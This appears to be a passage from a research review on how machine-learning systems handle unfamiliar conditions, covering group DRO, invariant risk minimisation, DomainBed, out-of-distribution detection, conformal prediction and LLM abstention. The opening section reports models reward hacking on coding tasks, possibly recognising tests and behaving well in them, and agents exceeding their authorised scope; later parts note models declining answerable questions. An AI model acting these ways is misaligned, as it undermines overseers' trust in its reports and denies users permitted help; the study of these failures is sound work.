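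In a stricter test, the extra conversations were all about health, and the model trained on them still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. On one set of impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement but still a poor score. When the researchers used conversations from all the domains but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the gains must have come from rewarding good conduct rather than from the conversations themselves.

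A model could also do well on such evaluations by refusing more requests. This one did refuse more often than the other model, 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chat. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. It did better on 14 of 16 evaluations that used data from real users, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The researchers accept that this does not rule out the possibility that the model was recognising tests.

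They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell, where a full score is 1.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model after training on good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules of conduct | 0.27 | 0.16 |

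Both models became worse at medicine, as intended, but the damage spread much less in the second. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the first model had received none of the reinforcement learning, so a long course of ordinary training might have given similar protection. OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own models, partly with internal evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat.

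These results support the optimists' view that good conduct learned in one domain can carry over to others. But the new conditions were mostly new topics and tasks, and unlike Ev's humans, the model did not create them through its own discoveries. Soares wrote in 2022 that models answering moral questions well would not reassure him. Good conduct in conversation may also be a poor guide to what agents do when they act on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during evaluations, though such incidents alone do not show whether an agent had learned a wrong goal or misjudged its limits.

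## Which training methods make behaviour hold up better?

Engineers have proposed many ways to train systems to cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Most are variations on ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error. Ordinary training relies on the assumption that the conditions of use will match the training distribution. The other methods rely on weaker assumptions about what will stay the same, and each helps only where its assumption is true.

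### More varied training data

Developers can widen the training distribution until it includes new conditions, or at least comes close to them. Data augmentation does this by altering existing examples and keeping their labels, for example by cropping a photograph at random, flipping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way of removing features. A network that trains on the same cow in green, blue and grey fields can't rely on the colour green. Augmentation therefore works when it disrupts the spurious feature and leaves the useful one intact. Turning pictures grey would not stop a network from using the texture of grass, and it would remove the colour a network needs to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

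In domain randomisation, engineers vary a simulator's lighting, textures or friction at random during training, hoping that the real world will resemble one more variation. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The method can't prepare a robot for something the simulator leaves out, such as a cable that snags.

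In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested how much variety agents need in training to do well on new levels of a game. They used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, for the same number of steps, and tested them on new levels. With small sets, the agents did far better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game. Scores on new levels started to improve at around 500 training levels, but in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. In many games, agents trained on more levels also did better on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set may have helped the agents learn the harder ones.

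They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, as in older video games. The agents mastered the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. Tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen is only a mild test of unfamiliar conditions, because the same program generates the training levels and the new ones. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, which is as many levels as in the largest Procgen set. The variety in those levels made the agents skilful on new ones, but the agents ignored the coin when the researchers moved it, because its position had never varied during training.

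Open-ended training keeps generating new tasks as the agent improves, so it relies less on anyone guessing what to vary. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 different games in a simulated world called XLand, favouring games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time. The agents then earned at least some reward on every new test level that people could solve, though that is a low standard. Developers have since begun to generate whole worlds with neural networks, as DeepMind did with Genie 3 in 2025. This is closer to the diversify-and-filter process that Lehman and colleagues admire in evolution, but the generator still limits what an agent can encounter. A generator that learned from existing videos will probably produce few situations unlike all of them.

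### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, assumes that the new conditions will be a different mixture of groups that the training data already contain. It chooses the model whose largest average loss over the groups is smallest:

minimise max_g L_g(f)

where L_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g.

Of the 1,000 invented photographs of cows and camels, 950 show the animal on its usual background and 50 show it on the wrong one.

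| Rule | Error on usual backgrounds | Error on unusual backgrounds | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Shape | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ordinary training leads to the background rule because it has the lower average error, while group DRO leads to the shape rule. The shape rule is wrong at most 10% of the time in each group, so it is also wrong at most 10% of the time in any mixture of the two, even if the backgrounds are swapped. However, its average error in the original conditions is 10%, double the background rule's 5%.

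In practice, the training program gives more weight to groups with larger losses and repeats this as the model changes. Suppose the 50 unusual photographs start with 5% of the weight, and the program multiplies each group's weight by e raised to the power of its error. The background rule has an error of 1 on the unusual group and 0 on the other, so the unusual group's weight is multiplied by e ≈ 2.72 and its share rises to about 12.5%. The background rule's weighted error is now also about 12.5%, while the shape rule's is still 10%, so a single step switches the choice from the background rule to the shape rule.

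Group DRO requires someone to know the groups and label the examples by group. It also fails if a large network fits every training example perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is nothing to rebalance. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found that they had to restrain the network, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping training early. With such restraints, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in two image tasks and one language task. The groups in those tests were all present in training. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* that reweighting can't supply information about conditions the data never covered.

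### Looking for invariant features

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between training environments to work out which features are stable. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes its aim as a representation for which a single classifier is optimal in all the training environments at once. In symbols, a network φ turns each input into features, a classifier w turns the features into an answer, and training minimises the total error

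Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ)

under the condition that, for those features, no other classifier would do better than w in any environment e.

Suppose photographs come from two countries where cows and camels are equally common. The animals stand on their usual background 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second, while shape correctly identifies 90% of them in both. If φ keeps only the background, the best classifier gives an animal on grass a 0.8 probability of being a cow in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single classifier is best in both, so the background fails the condition. If φ keeps only the shape, the best probability is 0.9 in both countries, so shape passes. The example depends on probabilities, because the best classifier that answered only "cow" or "camel" would be the same in both countries, and the background would pass too.

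This method would not reject the background if the animals stood on their usual one 90% of the time in both countries, because the background would be equally reliable in each. It can also reject a useful feature. If photographers in the second country stood further away, so that shape was right only 80% of the time there, shape would fail the condition even though it doesn't depend on the scenery. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2020 that even in a simple linear setting, IRM may need more training environments than there are independent spurious features. A collection of photographs from the internet could contain thousands of such features. They also showed that with more complex relationships, IRM can fail badly unless the new conditions are close enough to the training ones.

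Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The network had to classify each digit as below five or not. The researchers reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 17.1% on the test, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and one trained with IRM scored 66.9%.

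### Does ordinary training do just as well?

That success did not carry over well to broader tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common set of tests for training methods. They used it to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image collections, including the camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues and a version of the coloured digits. In each test they hid one environment, such as sketches or a particular camera site, and trained on the others. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

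Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of the penalty in IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing them. The first picks the settings with the best accuracy on set-aside examples from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the one left out. The third uses labelled examples from the hidden environment, which is unrealistic because anyone who had them could train on them. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden environments. CORAL makes a network's internal features have similar averages and correlations in every environment.

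| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen by leaving one out | Settings chosen on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of its three model-selection procedures. Ordinary training also beat the best published results the paper lists for four of the datasets. The paper suggests that a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning may explain this, and acknowledges that other methods might gain as much from the same changes.

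The coloured digits show why the choice of settings matters. With settings chosen on the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. With settings chosen on the training environments, both scored about 52%. Colour usually predicts the label in training, so an engineer who picks the version with the highest training-environment accuracy will tend to pick one that uses colour, whatever method produced it. IRM's small overall lead in the last column comes entirely from the digits. On the other six collections, it averaged 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

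DomainBed does not show that IRM is useless for the problem it was designed to solve. In the six other collections, the environments differ mostly in the style or content of the pictures, and probably not in how the pictures relate to their labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that some of the tests are realistic. They ask why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, when an engineer who needed to classify them would collect and label a few.

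### What later comparisons found

More recent comparisons broadly agree, though some show larger gains than DomainBed did. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on networks that use a phone's motion sensors to tell whether its owner is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. It compared 13 training objectives and found that the alternatives rarely beat ordinary training consistently. Changing the network's design helped more, and combining changes sometimes helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

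A classifier could more easily tell apart data from two phone positions on the body within one study than data from two studies that had placed the phone in the same position. An engineer who prepared only for new users and new phones might therefore have missed the larger shift.

Choosing settings was as serious a problem as in DomainBed. Napoli and Borin saved several versions of each network during training and compared the one that did best on the training conditions with the one that did best on the new ones. Choosing on the training conditions captured only 53% of the available gain for new datasets and 26% for new positions on the body. Training had often produced better versions, but identifying them required data from the new conditions.

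Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks that combine different kinds of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ordinary training. Their results for one method, MOOSA, are somewhat more encouraging. MOOSA gives the network extra exercises, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. When networks trained on several environments, MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons, by about 3.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in diagnosing motor faults, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ordinary training scored 69.9%. A network trained on the target conditions scored 99.9%, so most of the loss remained. Another method, MBCD, was among the best at recognising actions in video but slightly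 worse than ordinary training at diagnosing faults, which suggests that a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

A new method's apparent gain can also depend on how well the methods it is compared with were tuned. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that a method called SAGM scores 86.4% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, while ordinary training scores 83.8%, a gap of 2.6 points. But ordinary training scored 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed, which would reduce the gap to 0.7 points. The two studies may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is only rough.

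Some new methods do not improve on ordinary training. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 384 training runs comparing ordinary training with versions of a method that rescales a network's internal features. The full method scored 0.8 to 3.0 points lower than ordinary training on all four image collections, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

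There may be a theoretical reason why ordinary training is so hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2024 study of prediction rules that use only the input. That study concluded that, under common assumptions, no other method for learning such rules could fundamentally improve on ordinary training in the worst case. This result does not cover methods that also use information about the new environment, such as a batch of unlabelled examples. But the same paper cites tests on ten datasets in which adding unlabelled data often failed to help.

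### Keeping what a model already knows

Developers now often start with a large model that has already trained on varied data, such as CLIP, and fine-tune it for a particular job. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for labelling every part of a picture, reports that older methods were designed to learn general features from the training examples, while newer ones are designed to preserve the general knowledge that the large model already has. Fine-tuning can damage that knowledge. For example, a network tuned on photographs may get better at photographs but worse at sketches.

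A simple remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the tuned ones and α for the share given to the tuned ones. With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.4. The result is one network of the usual size, so it costs no more to run. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues tried this with CLIP. Compared with earlier fine-tuning methods, it raised accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points, and accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose, by 1.6 points.

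Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works only if the networks between them also perform well, which tends to be true when fine-tuning has not moved the weights far. Two networks trained separately from different random weights usually produce a useless average, because they store what they have learned in different places. The method also depends on the original model performing well in the new conditions. If it does so only because its training data covered them, as CLIP's probably covered sketches, averaging preserves the benefit of that wide coverage rather than an ability to handle something new.

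Ensembles combine several models by averaging either their weights or their answers. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that they often bring substantial improvements, while special training objectives do not consistently beat ordinary training. Ensembling rests on a different assumption, that the models will make different mistakes. If every model relies on the same misleading cue, such as the grass in a photo, averaging their answers will not help.

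### Priors from language models

A learner could also get task-specific information from outside its training data. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues took such information from language models and gave it to simple statistical models that predict an outcome by adding up weighted features, such as a person's age and years of education. Each weight began with a prior, a range of values considered plausible before the data are considered.

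One study used a language model to set the prior for age in a model that predicts income. It gave the language model a phrase such as "The impact of age on income is" and recorded the probabilities of "positive" (P₊) and "negative" (P₋) as the next word. The score is ln(P₊ / P₋), so probabilities of 3% and 1% would give ln 3, or about 1.1. The study repeated this with ten wordings and used the average score as the centre of the prior and the spread as its width. Inconsistent answers therefore produced a wide prior, which the data could easily outweigh.

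They then removed part of the training data from each of 15 datasets and tested on the whole population. In the income data, they removed everyone under 28. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The plain prior makes every weight likely to be fairly close to zero and contains no knowledge about particular features.

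| Dataset | Shifted training data | With a plain prior | With the language model's prior | Unshifted training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.414 | 0.510 | 0.745 | 0.809 |
| Cancer recurrence | 0.542 | 0.567 | 0.696 | 0.998 |
| Kidney disease | 0.822 | 0.715 | 0.901 | 0.993 |
| Bank marketing | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.652 | 0.878 |

On the income task, the language model's prior recovered 84% of the performance lost in the shift. This is the most impressive classification result, but Rezaeimanesh and colleagues had also used the income data to choose the language model and the number of wordings. The cancer result is better evidence that the method works on other data, because the data came from a hospital group and had not been published, so no language model could have memorised them.

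The language model's prior did harm where general knowledge did not match local conditions. It made predictions of whether customers would respond to a bank's phone calls much worse, because responses depend on the particular campaign. For a power plant's output, the average squared error on the shifted data was 515. The language model's prior only reduced it to 510, while the plain prior reduced it to 24. The language model's prior correctly included the fact that hot weather lowers output, but the size of the effect was wrong for that plant.

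Rezaeimanesh and colleagues report that the method recovered 42% of the lost performance on average. This average counts datasets where the method did harm as zero, and would be about 34% if those datasets counted as negative. The method is also sensitive to wording. The income score ranged from 0.636 to 0.767 depending on how the researchers described the same features, and on a stroke dataset, using 15 wordings instead of 10 lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.39.

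These results support a moderate version of the evolutionary psychologists' argument. Prior knowledge about a domain can keep a learner from being misled by its experience, if that knowledge is true in the new conditions. But here a general learning procedure had acquired the knowledge from text, so nobody had to build it in by hand.

### Building in structure

Some designs assume only that relationships have a certain form. The additive model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested adds up smooth curves, one for each feature and each pair of features. Suppose a house-price dataset has no homes between 100 and 150 square metres. A smooth curve can continue the trend across the gap. A method based on decision trees divides homes into groups and predicts the same price for every home in a group, so it tends to extend a neighbouring group's price into the gap.

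Dimitriadis and colleagues made the test hard by using a search program to find gaps where simpler models failed. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, and kept the 22 of 40 datasets on which a comparison made sense. Their smooth model lost less accuracy than the tree-based LightGBM on 18 of the 22. Its average advantage was 0.247 in R², but two datasets supplied more than half of that, and the median was only about 0.12. Smoothness therefore helped across moderate gaps, but it was not enough on 13 of the excluded datasets, about a third of the original 40, where neither model did better in the gaps than always predicting the average.

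Assuming a causal structure is more ambitious. If engineers know that a disease affects a scan in one way and the scanner affects it in another, they can model the two separately and replace only the scanner part of the model when a hospital buys a new scanner. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have such causal knowledge to cope with a wide enough range of shifts, but their theorem does not provide a way to get it. Modular designs rely on a similar assumption, that new conditions will recombine familiar parts. This approach worked in the simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues, but the environments there did consist of separate parts. In a real problem, an engineer who divides the system in the wrong places may make it less able to learn.

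### Tools instead of further training

In their 2026 position paper, Wang and colleagues argue that methods that only adjust a model cannot solve the problem, because some inputs lie beyond a "parameter coverage ceiling", meaning that no feasible change to the weights would let the model handle them. These inputs require either information that the model lacks and cannot infer from its input, such as the contents of a private document, or exact computation, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers.

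One proposal is to build systems that respond differently to different kinds of unfamiliarity. Such a system works out how an input is unfamiliar, chooses a response, uses something outside the model, and checks the result, starting again if the check fails. It might search for a missing fact, use a calculator for multiplication, or adapt the model to an unfamiliar type of medical image. It could also pass a case to a person. A system that searches before every answer doesn't qualify, because it doesn't choose its response.

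The argument about missing information is sound but nearly true by definition. The argument about computation is weaker, because Wang and colleagues sketch it rather than prove it and rely partly on a 2023 study of language models. Also, a model that writes out its steps can do calculations that it could not do in one go.

They report no experiments of their own. Their evidence is that search, tools and self-checking have spread through many fields, and that self-checking seems to help most on harder problems. But a hard problem can still be a familiar one, like the half-hidden bicycle in the photograph. To test their claim, researchers would have to compare a system that chooses its response with one that uses the same tools in a fixed order, on problems known to be absent from training.

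Wang and colleagues concede that tools bring new kinds of failure, since a search can return the wrong document and small errors can build up over many steps. They answer that people can at least inspect a retrieved document, whereas a fact the model invented has no source to inspect, but this helps only if somebody checks the document. They also withdraw an earlier claim that their approach includes all the others, because training shapes the model before it uses any tool, and a better-trained model will probably choose its tools better.

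Tools don't correct a wrong goal either. A map of each level would have helped the CoinRun agent reach the right-hand wall sooner, but it would still have ignored the coin. Even when a system has the right goal, tools help only if the model first detects that an input is unfamiliar, and it learned to do that from the same training as everything else. The cow classifier was 95% confident when the backgrounds were swapped, so uncertainty would not have triggered a lookup.

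## Can a system recognise new conditions, and then adapt or stop?

A system that can detect when conditions have changed can stop or learn from the new examples. Engineers can add this ability after training, even if the model gets no better at unfamiliar problems. They need a signal that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and a network's own confidence is often a poor signal.

### Confidence and distance

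Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top answer. To calculate probabilities, the network gives each possible answer a number, raises e to the power of each number, and divides each result by their total. With two possible answers, confidence depends only on the gap between their numbers. A gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

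A network's confidence can rise as its inputs become less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLUs, common components that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula within each. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region it never leaves, where the gap between the scores of the top two answers grows roughly in proportion to the input's size. Making the input ten times as large then turns a gap of 1 into a gap of about 10, and a confidence of 73% into one of 99.995%. For almost any input scaled up this way, confidence approaches 100%, so a stricter confidence threshold does not help.

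The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so it does not directly apply to photographs, although Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can produce images on which a network is wrongly confident. They also showed that a radial basis function network avoids the problem, because it compares each input with stored examples and gives every answer about the same probability when the input is far from all of them. When they trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on pictures of random noise, confidence also fell on real pictures of unrelated things. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra possible answer that provably outweighs the others as an input moves away from the training data.

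Other detectors ignore the answer and look at the network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to it. A method that Lee and colleagues published in 2018 measures how far a new input's features z lie from the average μ for each class:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With only one feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averages 10 for cows with a standard deviation of 2, a picture that scores 18 is four standard deviations away, which is suspicious no matter how confident the network is.

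This distance depends only on the features the network has learned. A classifier that tells cows from camels by the background alone will place a cow on sand among the camels, at a normal distance from their average, and neither score would flag the image as unusual.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital may care more about how accurate a model will be on its scans overall than about which scans are unfamiliar. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways to predict overall accuracy from unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, nearly all of them image collections.

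Average thresholded confidence is one of the better methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data. Suppose a model labels 90% of a set of familiar pictures correctly, and its confidence is above 0.7 for 90% of the set. The method then sets its threshold at 0.7. If only 60% of the new pictures pass that threshold, it predicts 60% accuracy on them. Another good method compares the answers of several models, because models that agree more on new data tend to be more accurate on it.

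Yu and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked the models on each dataset. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right, and a negative correlation means the models the method rated highly tended to do worse. They counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7.

| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures with added noise or blur | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
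| The new ImageNet test by Recht and colleagues | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife pictures from new camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays from the worst-served patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The thresholded confidence method worked on 19 of the 29 datasets, and the agreement method worked on 20. Most methods handled artificial noise well, and earlier studies had relied heavily on tests with this kind of noise. The failures on tissue slides are consistent with Miller and colleagues' finding that accuracy at familiar hospitals barely predicted accuracy at the new one.

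The failure on blond men is easier to explain. Most blond people in the training pictures were women, so the networks confidently labelled blond men as not blond. To check that a misleading clue was to blame, Yu and colleagues divided another collection by type of object, which produced groups without such a clue. On those groups, the five methods they tried had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Methods that rely on confidence therefore tend to fail when a model has learned a misleading clue.

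A method could rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Its estimates would be good enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether any of them is safe to use.

### Answering only some questions

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results using two standard measures: coverage, the proportion of questions the model answers, and risk, the proportion of those answers that are wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off for a well-calibrated model given 1,000 questions. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns nothing.

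| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Coverage | Risk | Total if an error costs 3 | Total if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24% | 40 | −1,400 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 16% | 288 | −480 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 8% | 340 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 2% | 184 | 160 |

The best threshold for answering depends on the penalty for an error, L. If a right answer scores 1 and declining to answer scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when p > L / (1 + L), so the best threshold is 0.75 when the penalty is 3 and 0.9 when it is 9.

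All this assumes that confidence stays calibrated. The cow classifier's confidence stays at 95% when the backgrounds are swapped, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 would not stop any of its wrong answers.

Abstaining is also useful only when there is a safe fallback. A system that reads X-rays can refer uncertain cases to a doctor, but a self-driving car on a motorway cannot safely stop where it is.

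### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a hospital has a network that gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and 99 scans with known diagnoses that were not used in training. An engineer scores each scan as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means that the network did badly. The engineer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, which might be 0.7. For each new scan, the system lists every diagnosis that scores 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

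If the new scan comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes that diagnosis. In general, with n other scans and an acceptable miss rate of α, the engineer takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, though its lists will be long.

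The 90% is an average, so the lists could include the right diagnosis for almost every adult but for far fewer children. A shift can also break the guarantee. The cow classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 for 95% of its training pictures, so those pictures score 0.05. An engineer who wanted 90% reliability would set the limit at 0.05, and each list would contain one answer. After the swap, only 5% of the lists would contain the right answer.

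In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to repair the guarantee under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule does not. Each of the old examples gets a weight:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

If 20% of the old hospital's patients are over 70 and 60% of the new hospital's are, each scan from a patient over 70 gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, and every other scan gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The engineer then finds the cut-off from the weighted scores.

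Engineers can estimate these weights from unlabelled scans, but errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. The method also has no scans to reweight for patients over 70 if the old hospital never treated any, and it does not help if the same scan now indicates a different disease. A 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès handles any kind of shift, provided the right answers arrive later. It makes the lists longer after each miss and slightly shorter after each success. This keeps the miss rate close to its target over the long run, but the method may miss often just after a sudden change.

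### Do language models stop when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One question is how much medicine to give a dog, given the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often made up the missing information, sometimes after expressing doubt in their written steps. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models show internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

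Kirichenko and colleagues tested only models released by early 2025, so these results are dated. In Golsefid's tests, somewhat later models did reliably decline maths problems with missing information.

Questions about obscure facts come closer to testing unfamiliar conditions, because the training text rarely mentioned those facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's.

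Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer models that guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a newer benchmark, penalises wrong answers more than abstentions.

Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four abstained more when the penalty was higher. But when the penalty was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

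A model that abstains more may also be responding only to the prompt's wording, rather than to the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

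Engineers can instead apply the threshold outside the model, after correcting its confidence with labelled examples. But the correction may not work on new questions. When Moon corrected the models' confidence using one set of factual questions and applied the correction to another set, a threshold of 0.75 scored worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain".

Developers can also train a model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compared one such method, TruthRL, with a threshold applied outside the model, which they adjusted so that both methods answered the same number of questions. About 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, almost the same as for the best outside threshold. TruthRL still made fewer errors, because its training had also improved its answers. The researchers then trained a model purely for accuracy and added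 an outside threshold. This combination's risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Engineers can also change how many questions it answers without retraining the model.

Models can also abstain too much. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. A user who gets no answer half the time may turn to a less cautious model.

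### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a model's weights while the model is in use. The best-known method, Tent (2021), needs only unlabelled inputs and works on one batch at a time. A network usually rescales its internal features by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread, and Tent recalculates both from each new batch. If the new pictures are all darker than the training pictures, this alone may remove much of the difference.

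The network then gives each picture a set of probabilities, and Tent computes their entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is high when the probabilities are similar and zero when one answer has a probability of 1. For two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.67, and for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33. Tent then uses gradient descent to lower the average entropy across the batch, adjusting only the few weights that rescale and shift the features. It repeats this with the next batch, starting from the adjusted weights.

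Lowering the entropy can help when the network's leading answers are mostly right, because making the network surer of them may also correct some doubtful cases. But Tent doesn't use the right answers, so if the network calls a cow on sand a camel with a probability of 0.6, lowering the entropy pushes that probability towards 1. The adjusted network then makes more confident mistakes on the next batch, and Tent reinforces those too. Entropy is also at its minimum if the network gives every picture the same answer with complete confidence.

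Networks sometimes collapse in this way. Niu and colleagues found in 2023 that this can happen when batches are small, mix several kinds of shift or contain mostly one class, all of which are common in real use. They made adaptation more stable by ignoring inputs that would cause large, unreliable changes to the weights. In the same year, Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods on long sequences of changing pictures. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. A method that restored the original weights at regular intervals did as well as the others or better.

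### Training on the problem itself

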